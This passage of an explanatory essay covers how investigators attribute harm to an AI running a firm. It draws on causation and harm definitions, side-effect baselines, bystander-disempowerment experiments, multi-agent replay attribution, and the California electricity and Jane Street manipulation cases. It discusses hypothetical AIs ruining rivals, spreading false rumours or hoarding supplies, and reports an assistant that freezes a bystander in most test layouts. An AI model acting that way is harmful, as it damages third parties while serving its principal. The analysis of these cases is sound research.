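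A commissioner of the Sny district called the model "merely an educated guess" and preferred to rely on the river's history. The model depends on its assumptions, and American Rivers is an advocacy group. But past floods are hard to interpret without accounting for their size, as a dispute on a smaller river shows.

During record floods on the Meramec River in 2015 and 2017, the town of Valley Park, Missouri, stayed dry behind a $50 million levee while towns on both sides of it flooded. Many residents of those towns blamed the levee. Before building it, the Army Corps of Engineers had predicted that it would add less than 5 inches to a severe flood, and only within a few miles. ProPublica's *Flood Thy Neighbor* reports that the Corps never checked this prediction afterward. A scientist later calculated that the levee and other development had raised the water by a foot at Eureka, 12 miles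 upstream. Reporters then discovered that the government had moved the gauge there a few months before the flood. Correcting for the move made the extra foot disappear, although the scientist stands by his analysis.

Nobody knows how much the levee raised the water closer to Valley Park. The gauge beside it records the river's height but not its flow, the amount of water passing each second. Without the flow, a higher flood could mean either that the levee pushed the water up or that more water came down the river. In a 2011 study, two scientists used records of both height and flow at 13 other Midwestern levees to compare floods with similar flows before and after construction. The water was higher afterwards in all 13 cases, once by more than 5 feet. Other building on the floodplain may have contributed, since it also takes up room the river would have used.

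If every district raised its levees by 3 feet, the river would have less land to spread over and would rise between them. Each district would gain less than 3 feet of protection, and towns without a levee would flood more deeply. This may already have begun. When John Lyng, a former mayor of Hannibal, Missouri, heard the news about his neighbours' levees, he called for a taller wall around his own city.

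House prices give a rough idea of how much of a levee's benefit comes at other people's expense. In *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, Bradt and Aldy (2023) examined repeat sales of homes near levees that the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. A levee raised the value of the homes it protected by 2.8 percent on average and lowered the value of nearby unprotected homes by as much as 1.1 percent. In total, protected homes gained $862 million and the others lost $631 million, which offset almost three-quarters of the gain. In a later version, Bradt and Aldy put the increase at 3 to 4 percent and the decrease at 1 to 5 percent. These figures reflect only the risks that buyers knew about.

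About 30 percent of the projects in the 2023 draft lowered home values in a county other than the one they protected. Local officials help pay for a levee and later run it, but they have little reason to count losses in another county. The owner of an AI similarly has little reason to count losses outside the AI's own sphere.

### What to record about an AI

Much of the information that these comparisons need is easy to collect at the time and difficult to reconstruct afterwards. An observer who wants to explain an AI's success later should keep records of:

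- **Reserves.** The cash, stock, insurance and fixed-price contracts that the sphere held when the AI arrived, and every change since, with its cost. The starting figures separate inherited insulation from built insulation.
- **Refusals.** Each customer, applicant or case that the AI turned away, how risky it looked on that day and what became of it.
- **Links cut.** Suppliers that the AI dropped, credit that it withdrew and services that it stopped sharing. If an AI stops lending to a struggling customer, it avoids a loss but may also cause the failure that it feared.
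- **Scarce supplies bought early.** How much the AI bought, what share of the available supply that was, and its reasons for buying. Stock that other firms could easily replace is a reserve, but the last of a limited supply comes from somebody else.
- **Who bore the cost.** The people or firms that lost when the AI protected its sphere, how much they lost, and whether they had agreed to take the risk.

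Agreement matters because protection nearly always moves some risk to another party. If a storm destroys the AI's insured warehouse, the insurer loses money, but it accepted that risk in return for a premium. Pike County received no payment for the risk of extra water from across the river.

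## When did the AI's actions cause the losses elsewhere?

The methods described so far mostly estimate an AI's effect on other firms as a group, but the owner of a closed firm will want to know whether the AI caused that particular failure. If ten more firms close in markets with the AI than in markets without it, the comparison doesn't show which firms closed because of the AI. People who agree that the AI caused a loss may still disagree about whether it did any harm, because firms lose customers to better competitors all the time.

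### Where the but-for test fails

The rough definition used so far is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. It gives sensible answers in simple cases, such as the harm in the ten-sphere example.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the loss. Suppose an AI's firm and another large firm cut their prices on the same day, and either cut alone would have bankrupted a small rival. The rival would still have gone bankrupt without the AI's cut, and also without the other firm's, so the test implies that neither cut caused the bankruptcy.

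The but-for test also fails in cases of *pre-emption*, where one cause acts first and stops a second from acting. Suppose an AI buys the last stock of a raw material on Monday, and a small manufacturer closes on Friday because it has none. If the AI had not bought the stock, a trading company would have bought it on Tuesday, and the manufacturer would still have closed. By the but-for test, then, the AI did not cause the closure. The trading company did not cause it either, because it never bought the stock.

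### Actual causation

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* that handles both cases. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a later version of it, which has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Without the cause, the outcome would have been different, if the analyst may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were.
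3. No smaller part of the cause would meet the second condition alone.

The but-for test is the special case in which the analyst holds nothing fixed.

To apply the definition to the manufacturer, let A be 1 if the AI buys the stock, T be 1 if the trader buys it, and F be 1 if the manufacturer fails. Two equations describe how the events depend on each other:

T = 1 − A

F = 1 if A = 1 or T = 1, and otherwise 0

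| | AI buys (A) | Trader buys (T) | Manufacturer fails (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the AI's purchase | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove it and hold T at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the but-for test, in which the manufacturer still fails. In the third row, the analyst removes the AI's purchase but holds T at 0, meaning the trader still doesn't buy. The manufacturer now survives, so the AI's purchase was an actual cause. The analyst may hold T at 0 only because that was its real value.

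In the case of the two price cuts, holding the other firm's cut fixed doesn't help, because that cut really happened and was enough to bankrupt the rival. The rival survives only if both cuts are removed, so the two cuts together are the cause, and each is part of it.

Which test to use depends on the decision. An owner deciding whether to keep the AI needs the but-for test, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI. Matched replacement, as in CEO Arena, makes that comparison and would show no effect on the manufacturer, which would have closed either way. A court deciding who should compensate the manufacturer may care more that the AI's firm took the stock.

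Whether the AI's purchase counts as a cause also depends on how the analyst describes the events. If the model records only whether the stock was gone by Wednesday, it contains no separate fact about the trader to hold fixed, and the purchase no longer counts as a cause. Beckers and colleagues accept that such choices are debatable, but argue that people can't debate them properly until someone writes the model down.

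### How many of the failures were due to the AI?

Investigators often know how many firms failed but not whether each one would have survived without exposure to the AI's actions. They can still estimate the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a firm that was exposed and failed would have survived without the exposure.

Suppose that 60 percent of firms exposed to an AI's actions fail, against 40 percent of comparable unexposed firms. If exposure was as good as random, about 40 of every 100 exposed firms would have failed anyway. So at least 20 of the 60 failures happened only because of the exposure:

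probability of necessity ≥ (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 1/3

This is only a minimum, because the exposure may also have saved some firms. For instance, an AI that drives up the price of a material hurts firms that need it and helps firms that hold a lot of it. The table shows two very different ways for 100 firms to produce the same failure rates:

| Type of firm | Exposure saves nobody | Exposure saves 40 |
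|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 40 | 0 |
| Fails only if exposed | 20 | 60 |
| Fails only if unexposed | 0 | 40 |
| Survives either way | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 firms fail if all are exposed and 40 fail if none are. But exposure causes a third of the failures among exposed firms in the first column and all of them in the second. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived these limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). They also showed that if exposure never saves a firm, the lower limit is the exact share.

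The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Similar firms.** If the AI's firm mostly dealt with companies that were already weak, more than 40 percent of the exposed firms would have failed anyway, and one third is too high.
- **No effect on the unexposed firms.** If they survived partly by taking customers from exposed firms, the failure rate without the AI might have been 50 percent, which lowers the minimum to one sixth. If the AI hurt them too, and the rate would have been 30 percent, the minimum rises to one half.
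- **Enough firms.** Six failures out of ten against four out of ten could easily be chance.

The one-third figure is also an average over all the exposed firms that failed. If a court requires causation to be more likely than not, and has no other evidence about a particular firm, failure rates alone are enough only when exposed firms fail more than twice as often as unexposed ones. The figure is a but-for probability, so it leaves out any firm that the AI ruined shortly before something else would have.

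### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard idea in philosophy, that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a *default action* chosen by the analyst. If *U* measures how well off the person is:

harm = average of max(0, *U* under the default action − *U* under the actual action)

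Taking the larger of zero and the difference means one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. The main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. The second cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Survival is the same, but half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10 percent of patients.

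An average external effect can hide harm in the same way. If an AI lowers five rivals by 20 points each and raises five others by 20 points each, the average effect is zero even though five firms are worse off.

Richens and colleagues then gave harm extra weight by having a decision-maker maximise *U* minus λ times the harm. They tried this on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model based on randomised trials of different doses. The best dose fell from 19.3 milligrams a day with λ at zero to 17.3 with λ at 100. A dose slightly below the usual optimum could avoid 90 percent of the harm and lose only 2 percent of the average improvement in symptoms.

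"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so it excludes side effects. The figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which a trial can't observe directly. Still, they show that an action with nearly the best average result can do much less harm than the one with the best average. An AI's owner could look for similar trade-offs, though a market may not offer any in which such a small loss in average results prevents as much harm.

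The owner can't rely on penalising the AI whenever its rivals do badly, because that would punish it for losses it didn't cause and might teach it to avoid the wrong things. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, for any objective based only on actions and their actual outcomes, some change in circumstances would make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. They call an action needlessly harmful if another action would have done less harm and been at least as good on average for the person affected.

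Instead of a default action, Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the analyst treats as normal for the situation. An action harms someone if they end up below that level and the action is an actual cause of their ending up there rather than better off. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect one, but not in a country where they can't.

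They also define a stricter category of harm, which applies only when the alternative would have been no worse. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If the only alternative was a more serious crash, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. If the car could have alerted Bob, and he would have avoided both collisions, it did strictly harm him. The judgment therefore depends on which alternatives were available. The same question may arise when an AI's owner says that a rival would have suffered more without the AI.

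### Where the definitions disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful under the other definition. A doctor who follows the guidelines may give a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, that definition implies that the drug did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that giving no drug is the natural comparison for finding out whether the drug harmed the patient.

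The definitions also differ in how they treat causation. Richens and colleagues normally use the but-for test, but in cases of pre-emption they let the analyst leave out some of an action's consequences, such as the trader's response to the AI's purchase. Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the analyst too much freedom to get the desired answer.

In return, Richens and colleagues argue that analyses based on actual causation find harm where there is none. They imagine an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The soldier dies either way. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue attempt would have saved him, so the officer's decision counts as a harm. I find this a persuasive objection to using actual causation alone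 to assign blame, but actual causation is still useful for identifying who helped cause a loss.

Another objection concerns losses that someone else later reverses. Suppose a rival loses 40 points because of an AI's misconduct, and a government grant then restores them. If the default utility is what the rival had at the start, the rival has not ended up below it, so the AI did no harm by Beckers and colleagues' definition. Richens and colleagues can leave out the grant and count the 40-point loss.

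### Is a better product a harm?

Suppose that an AI's firm launches a better product, and a rival's profit falls from 100 to 60 as its customers leave. The external effect on the rival is −40. Whether that is a harm depends, under both definitions, on the default:

| Default | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps its customers: no new product, or a profit of 100 | Harm of 40 | Harm |
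| Firms compete fairly: the same new product, or a profit of 60 | No harm | No harm |

The second row fits how most people think about competition, since no firm has a right to keep customers who prefer something else. Investigators of California's electricity crisis made a similar choice when they compared actual prices with those a competitive market would have produced. But this default comes from a judgement about what firms owe each other, not from either definition.

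The definitions give different results when the AI competes both fairly and unfairly. Suppose the rival loses 30 to the AI's better product and another 10 to a false rumour, which leaves it at 60. If the default action is to offer the same product without spreading the rumour, Richens and colleagues' measure gives a harm of 10, all from the rumour.

For Beckers and colleagues, the matching default utility is 70. The rival is below 70 and would have reached it without the rumour, so the rumour harmed it. But the rival would have reached 90 without the better product, so the product now counts as a harm too. Richens and colleagues raise the same problem with a different example. The default can vary with the situation, but within one situation the same default must apply to every action.

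A default action therefore works better for separating an AI's misconduct from its fair competition, but it is also easier to abuse. If an AI regularly spreads rumours and its owner chooses "business as usual" as the default, the measured harm is zero. Someone other than the owner should choose the default, preferably before anyone knows the results.

### Three baselines

Researchers met the same problem when they tried to stop AI systems from causing damage as a side effect of their tasks. They needed a *baseline*, an alternative course of events to compare with what the AI did. In *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2019), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the starting state, what would have happened if the AI had never acted, and what would happen if it did nothing from the current step onward. Their measure penalises an AI for making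 situations harder to reach than they would be under the baseline.

Suppose a rival starts at 100 and an outside shock will take it down to 60. The AI's firm could lend the rival enough money to hold it at 90. The firm could also make the loan and then recall it, which would send the rival down to 60.

| Baseline | AI does nothing | AI lends | AI lends, then recalls the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Loss of 40 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 40 |
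| Inaction from the start | No effect | Gain of 30 | No effect |
| Inaction from each step | No effect | Gain of 30 | Gain of 30, then loss of 30 |

Failing to rescue the rival counts as a harm only under the starting-state baseline, because that baseline counts every change against the AI, including changes that other people want. An AI trained to avoid such changes might interfere with them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, it might take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

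Measuring against what would have happened if the AI had done nothing from the start avoids this problem but creates another. In a second environment, the AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the AI, so the AI can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back after collecting the reward. The recalled loan is similar, because the rival ends up where it would have been without the AI.

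The stepwise baseline counts the recall as a loss, because doing nothing at that point would have left the rival at 90. Alexander Turner and colleagues also used this baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their method penalises an action for changing how well the AI could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. It penalises increases as well as decreases, so that the AI has less reason to gather power it doesn't need.

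Stepwise inaction can miss harm that continues from an earlier decision. If an AI starts a damaging price war on Monday and could end it on Tuesday, doing nothing on Tuesday looks harmless. The analyst has to count the later damage against Monday's decision, which requires predicting how the price war would have continued.

Under both inaction baselines, no failure to rescue counts as harm, even when the AI had a duty to help. A reference manager can be a better baseline when there is such a duty. If an ordinary manager would have made the loan because of an earlier agreement, the AI's refusal caused the rival's loss of 30. Richens and colleagues treat doctors in the same way. A doctor who withholds treatment that the guidelines require harms the patient, while a passer-by who has no duty to the patient and walks past only fails to benefit them.

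### Losing options

An AI can also leave others with less control over what happens to them, even if their income hasn't fallen yet. A rival that can now buy only from the AI's firm may still be making money, but it has fewer ways to respond to the next price rise.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this kind of loss for a *bystander*, someone who shares an environment with an AI that is helping somebody else. They use *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions reveal about the state of the world a few steps later. If four equally likely actions lead to four different states, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, it is zero. The AI's effect is:

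disempowerment = bystander's empowerment under a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment under the AI

Both terms add up empowerment over a whole run, giving less weight to later steps. The AI disempowers the bystander if the result is above zero.

The researchers tested this in simulated grids of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. The assistant trains only to help the user. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, and gave the assistant one of two objectives: to increase the user's empowerment, or to infer the user's goal and help reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which it disempowered the bystander:

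| What the assistant can do | Increase user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant had both the lowest and highest rates, so ability alone doesn't explain the range. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to prevent them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop the bystander.

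The rates near 50 percent are harder to interpret. The definition counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised or lowered it at random would also disempower the bystander in about half of the layouts. The contrast between 27 and 96 percent is much stronger evidence that the objective matters.

Whether the AI caused a loss also depends on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box where it is because moving it never helps the user. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. They compare the trained assistant with one that moves at random, which will sometimes free the bystander by accident. But compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained one would have taken nothing away.

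In a further test, they trained the assistant to increase the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result, which the AI's owner would have to accept in order to protect bystanders.

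### Losses that several AIs cause together

When all the agents involved are software, investigators may be able to rerun the events. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would record each AI's model version, random seeds and the responses it received from other software. After a loss, investigators would replay the events many times with one AI's actions suppressed and measure that AI's effect as the drop in the probability of the loss.

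This is the but-for test again, so it can miss joint causes. Sardianos and colleagues warn that a harmful act could be spread across interchangeable AIs until no single one appears to matter. They therefore also suppress all the AIs at once and calculate a *synergy residual*:

residual = (effect of suppressing all − sum of the effects of suppressing each) / effect of suppressing all

Here is how it works with two AIs, when the loss is certain if neither is suppressed:

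| What caused the loss | Suppress first AI | Suppress second AI | Suppress both | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either AI was enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both AIs were necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A residual near 1 means the AIs caused the loss as a group, although removing any one of them would have made no difference. Pinter's model of many small firms is an example, since replacing one firm's AI does nothing to prevent the shared loss.

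The residual doesn't show what each AI did. If an AI also runs the trading company in the earlier example, suppressing either AI alone doesn't save the manufacturer but suppressing both does, so the residual is 1. Sardianos and colleagues would divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages each agent's contribution over every possible order of removal. That gives half the responsibility to the trader, which bought nothing. Their system also includes a replay that holds chosen events at their recorded values, as the definition of actual causation allows. Holding the trader's inaction fixed shows that the other AI's purchase was the cause.

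Nobody has yet tested the HANSARD design as a whole, and its creators say they haven't calibrated the residual. Companies often run several copies of a system in case one fails, and this innocent arrangement can also produce a high residual. Replay may be impossible if an AI's provider changes the model without notice. It would also be much less reliable in a market with human customers and managers, whose responses investigators would have to simulate. Suppressing an AI compares it with inaction, not with a reference manager.

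### Did the AI expect the harm?

An AI that ruined a rival by accident calls for a different response from one that expected to ruin it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about an AI's expectations by watching what it does. They assume that the AI correctly predicts how often each possible action leads to a good outcome, and that the observer knows these rates too.

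Even then, the observer can only narrow down the harm the AI expects. Suppose an AI knows that 60 percent of firms will fail if it carries out a plan, and 40 percent if it doesn't. As in the earlier table, the plan might ruin 20 firms in every 100 and save none, or ruin 60 and save 40. The AI may have a view about which is true, but the observer can't tell from its choice of plan what that view is.

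In general, if *p*₀ is the chance of a good outcome under the default action and *p* is the chance under the AI's action, the expected harm lies between these limits:

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*)

These limits follow from the definition of harm that Bellot and colleagues use, although the formula printed in their paper differs, apparently by mistake. In the example, *p*₀ is 0.6 and *p* is 0.4, so the range is 0.2 to 0.6. The paper's introduction understates what an observer can learn when it states that behaviour alone can't reveal the harm an AI perceives, since here the observer can be sure that the AI expected to ruin at least 20 firms in every 100.

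That minimum falls to zero when the action improves the average outcome. Both treatments in the medical example raise survival from 50 to 80 percent, so the expected harm from each is between 0 and 20 percent. An observer who knew only the survival rates could not tell whether an AI prescribing either treatment expected to kill anybody. Similarly, an AI whose plan helps most firms may know that it will ruin a few, and an observer could not tell this from the results. If the AI's predictions about the market are wrong, even these limits no longer apply, because the observer can't assume that the AI expected what happened.

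## How do investigators show that a firm profited from a crisis it helped create?

Whenever a firm makes a fortune while its customers or competitors are in trouble, regulators have to find out whether it helped cause that trouble. They can force the firm to hand over its trading records and messages, which often show what its staff expected to happen. They can't rerun the year with a different manager, as researchers can in a simulator.

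Investigators have had varying success. In the California electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, a regulator made findings and several traders pleaded guilty. In India, the securities regulator has accused the trading firm Jane Street of manipulating a share index. The firm denies it, and the accusation is unresolved. The American egg producer Cal-Maine has agreed to settle a government lawsuit over egg prices without admitting wrongdoing. The profits in all three cases had a possible innocent explanation, which was certainly partly true in California and the egg market.

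### California's electricity market

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The big utilities sold most of their gas-fired power stations in the state to five outside companies. They then had to buy power back for their customers, mostly no more than a day ahead. An auction set a single price for each hour, which every winning seller received. A separate body ran the grid and bought extra power at the last minute. The state had frozen the prices most households paid, so they had no reason to use less power when wholesale prices rose.

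California's wholesale electricity prices in the summer of 2000 were nearly 500 percent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999, according to *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002). By the following spring, northern California had suffered rolling blackouts and the state's largest utility was bankrupt.

The generators blamed the price rise on "market fundamentals". Natural gas had become more expensive, and so had the emissions permits that power stations near Los Angeles needed. Demand had grown, and a dry year had left less hydroelectric power to import from neighbouring states. All of this was true, but how much of the price rise it explained was disputed.

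The other explanation was that generators had kept some of their capacity off the market. Suppose a company owns 1,000 megawatts of capacity that costs $50 per megawatt-hour to run. If it runs everything, the price is $60 and it makes $10,000 an hour. If it leaves 200 megawatts idle and the shortage pushes the price to $120, it makes $70 on each of the remaining 800 megawatt-hours, or $56,000 an hour. The company can do this without its rivals' help, and they also receive $120.

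### The competitive benchmark

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what the power would have cost if no seller had been able to influence the price. They worked through the market hour by hour:

1. They took the amount of power that the grid needed, and subtracted what came from nuclear, hydroelectric and other plants whose output they treated as fixed.
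2. For each gas-fired unit, they calculated the cost of one more megawatt-hour from its fuel efficiency, the price of gas, the price of emission permits and its other running costs.
3. They simulated random breakdowns, at rates typical for each kind of unit.
4. They estimated how much less power other states would have sent at a lower price, since California's own plants would have had to replace it.
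5. They lined up the available units from cheapest to most expensive. The cost of the last unit needed was the competitive price.

The total bill then splits into three parts. Imagine an hour in which customers need 100 megawatt-hours. Cheap plants can supply 60 of them at a cost of $20 each, and more expensive plants have to supply the other 40 at a cost of $50 each. The competitive price is $50, so a competitive market would charge $5,000. Of this, $3,200 covers production costs. The other $1,800 is *scarcity rent*, the profit that the cheap plants make because the market also needs the expensive ones. If customers paid $120 per megawatt-hour, or $12,000, the remaining $7,000 comes from market power.

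These are the results for June to October of each year, in billions of dollars:

| | 1999 | 2000 | Increase | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs | 0.95 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 21% |
| Scarcity rents | 0.71 | 2.10 | 1.39 | 20% |
| Market power | 0.38 | 4.45 | 4.07 | 59% |
| Total | 2.04 | 8.98 | 6.94 | 100% |

The generators' explanation therefore accounted for 41 percent of the increase. Even in a perfectly competitive market, customers would have paid more than twice as much in 2000 as they had the year before, so large profits that summer were not in themselves evidence of wrongdoing. We also can't tell from the $4.45 billion who was responsible, because even a power station that ran at full capacity all summer collected the inflated price.

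One reason to trust the method is that it did not find market power everywhere. In the low-demand months of the first two years, Borenstein and colleagues found prices close to the competitive level. If they had left out a cost that every plant always pays, the gap should have appeared in those months too. This doesn't rule out a missing cost that arises only when the system is under strain.

### Power stations that stood idle

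Joskow and Kahn built a similar benchmark. In an early version of their paper, a large gap remained between actual and competitive prices in June, July and August, and they tentatively attributed it to market power and related market flaws.

Such a difference is only what the model fails to explain, so they also looked for the withheld power itself. They found that in the hours with the highest prices, many plants that could have run at a profit were not running at full capacity. In later work on the four large generators in southern California, they found strong evidence of withholding by three. The fourth, Duke Energy, had an incentive to produce and behaved differently. A generator has such an incentive when it has already sold its output at a fixed price, because it gains nothing if the market price rises. The contrast is useful because all four companies faced the same hot summer and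 used the same grid.

Generators replied that their plants were old, had been running unusually hard and kept breaking down. The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan, whose clients included generators, argued that the models left out too much of how a power station works. A large unit may take many hours to start, can change its output only gradually, and may have to hold back capacity as a reserve or to stay within emission limits. A plant that seems, in a model, to have held back profitable output may have had no practical way to sell more in that hour. They also argued that reasonable changes to the assumptions could greatly reduce the estimated gap.

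Mansur's *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* independently supports part of this objection. The usual method, applied to a market in the eastern United States, implied that production costs were 13 to 21 percent above the competitive level. Mansur found that this was an overestimate because the method ignored such constraints. However, that result concerns the waste from running the wrong plants. In California most of the disputed money was a transfer from buyers to sellers, and only a very large correction would remove a gap of $4.45 billion. Joskow and Kahn had a financial connection of their own, since Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy the expensive power, paid for their work.

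It is also unclear whether the generators acted together. Some studies found their behaviour consistent with each company acting alone. A company can raise prices by itself when demand hardly responds to price and capacity is short. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (2007) also finds that the generators withheld a lot of capacity, but presents evidence of coordination. The distinction matters because American antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors, while a company that raises prices on its own may break no antitrust rule. Electricity regulation is stricter because it requires wholesale prices to be "just and reasonable" whatever the reason for them.

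### What the records showed about Enron

Enron, a Texas energy trader, was not one of the five companies that had bought the power stations. Its traders' schemes became public in May 2002, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published a memo dated 6 December 2000 in which lawyers working for Enron described them.

One scheme, called Death Star, exploited payments for relieving congestion on power lines. Enron scheduled a delivery against the direction of the congestion and collected the payment, while scheduling the same power back to its starting point over lines the grid operator didn't control. No electricity had to move, and the congestion stayed as it was. In another scheme, called Ricochet, Enron bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import. The grid operator capped the price of power from inside the state but would pay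 more for imports when it urgently needed power.

These schemes are easier to judge than an idle power station, because there is no innocent reason to send power in a circle. A company that really relieved congestion would deserve the payment.

FERC's *Commission Readies Tough Action Based on Staff Report Citing Market Manipulation* (2003) reports that the agency's staff investigated for 13 months and concluded that a real imbalance between supply and demand had combined with a flawed market design to make "a fertile environment for market manipulation". The scarcity that the generators blamed also made manipulation profitable. FERC's *Summary of Findings* (2003) states that many strategies used by Enron and other companies broke anti-gaming rules that applied to them. The staff recommended making these companies give up the profits.

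The investigation also revealed a problem with the benchmarks. *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (Gelinas, 2003) describes how traders reported false gas prices and made "wash trades", in which two parties sell each other the same thing so that nothing changes hands overall. Borenstein and colleagues had treated the gas price as an ordinary cost. To the extent that traders had inflated it, some of the "production costs" in the table came from manipulation. The effect on the study's figures may be small, because its data end in October 2000, before the worst gas prices.

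A utility in Washington State later released recordings of Enron's telephone calls, which provided evidence that no cost model could. In January 2001, an Enron trader asked a worker at a Las Vegas power station to come up with a reason to shut it down. The plant shut down the next day, during rolling blackouts in northern California. In the outage statistics, this would have looked like another breakdown at an old plant.

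FERC had already ruled that spot electricity prices were unjust and unreasonable, and refunds and settlements followed for years. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's western trading desk, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in October 2002, and two other traders later pleaded guilty. The pleas settle whether Enron manipulated the market, but not how much of the $4.45 billion was its doing. The best evidence of intent concerns Enron, a trading firm that owned none of the big gas plants, while the best evidence of the size of the harm covers the whole market.

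### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty

In India the dispute is over the purpose of the trades. The Bank Nifty is an index of Indian bank shares. Traders can buy the shares or buy *options*, whose value depends on the index's final level. On some days trading in the options is far larger than trading in the shares, so a modest sum spent on shares might move the value of a much bigger position in options.

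The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued an interim order on 3 July 2025 accusing Jane Street, an American high-frequency trading firm, of exploiting this. The alleged strategy had two parts. In the morning, Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up, while taking a much larger position in options that would pay if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares and futures, pushing the index down. It lost money on the shares by buying high and selling low, but it made far more on the options.

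SEBI's main example is Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. According to the order, the firm bought about ₹4,370 crore of shares and futures (a crore is 10 million), while its options position was equivalent to betting about ₹32,115 crore against the index. It lost about ₹62 crore on the shares and futures and made about ₹735 crore on the options. SEBI put the total unlawful gains from such trading at about ₹4,843 crore, or roughly $570 million.

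Jane Street says this was index arbitrage, which is legal and usually helps markets work. If options imply a price of 101 for the index while the shares in it cost 100, a trader can buy the shares, use options to sell the index at 101, and keep the difference when the two prices meet. If the index falls, the trader loses money on the shares and gains on the options, so a loss on the shares is not suspicious in itself.

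The sizes of the two positions are harder to explain, because in a pure arbitrage the two sides are about equal and the trader doesn't care which way the index moves. Jane Street's options position that day was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures. For every ₹100 crore in shares and futures, a 1 percent fall in the index would have cost it ₹1 crore and earned it about ₹7.3 crore on the options. Most of the position was therefore a bet that the index would fall.

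Such a bet is not manipulation either. A firm might believe that the index is too high, bet against it and buy some shares to limit its risk, then sell them when the options expire. SEBI has to show that Jane Street's own buying and selling moved the index and that this was the purpose. Detailed order records could help. If the firm bought patiently at the best available prices, it was probably trying to buy shares cheaply, but if it repeatedly paid more than it needed to, it may have wanted the price to rise. Its results on days when it took similar options positions but bought few shares would also help.

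Jane Street and SEBI are now arguing over those records. Jane Street has asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over order logs showing the time, price, quantity and other party for each trade. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), SEBI replied that it had already shared everything it relied on, and that the identities of the other parties were irrelevant because it wasn't alleging collusion with them. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports that SEBI's lawyers called the amount of data Jane Street wanted "absurd" and told the tribunal that the firm should explain its trades instead.

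Jane Street also told the tribunal in September 2026 that earlier surveillance reports by India's National Stock Exchange, and SEBI's own earlier examination, had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If that is accurate, it weakens the case somewhat, because specialists looked at the same trading and did not see what SEBI now alleges. But the earlier reviews may not have compared the two markets as closely as the later one did.

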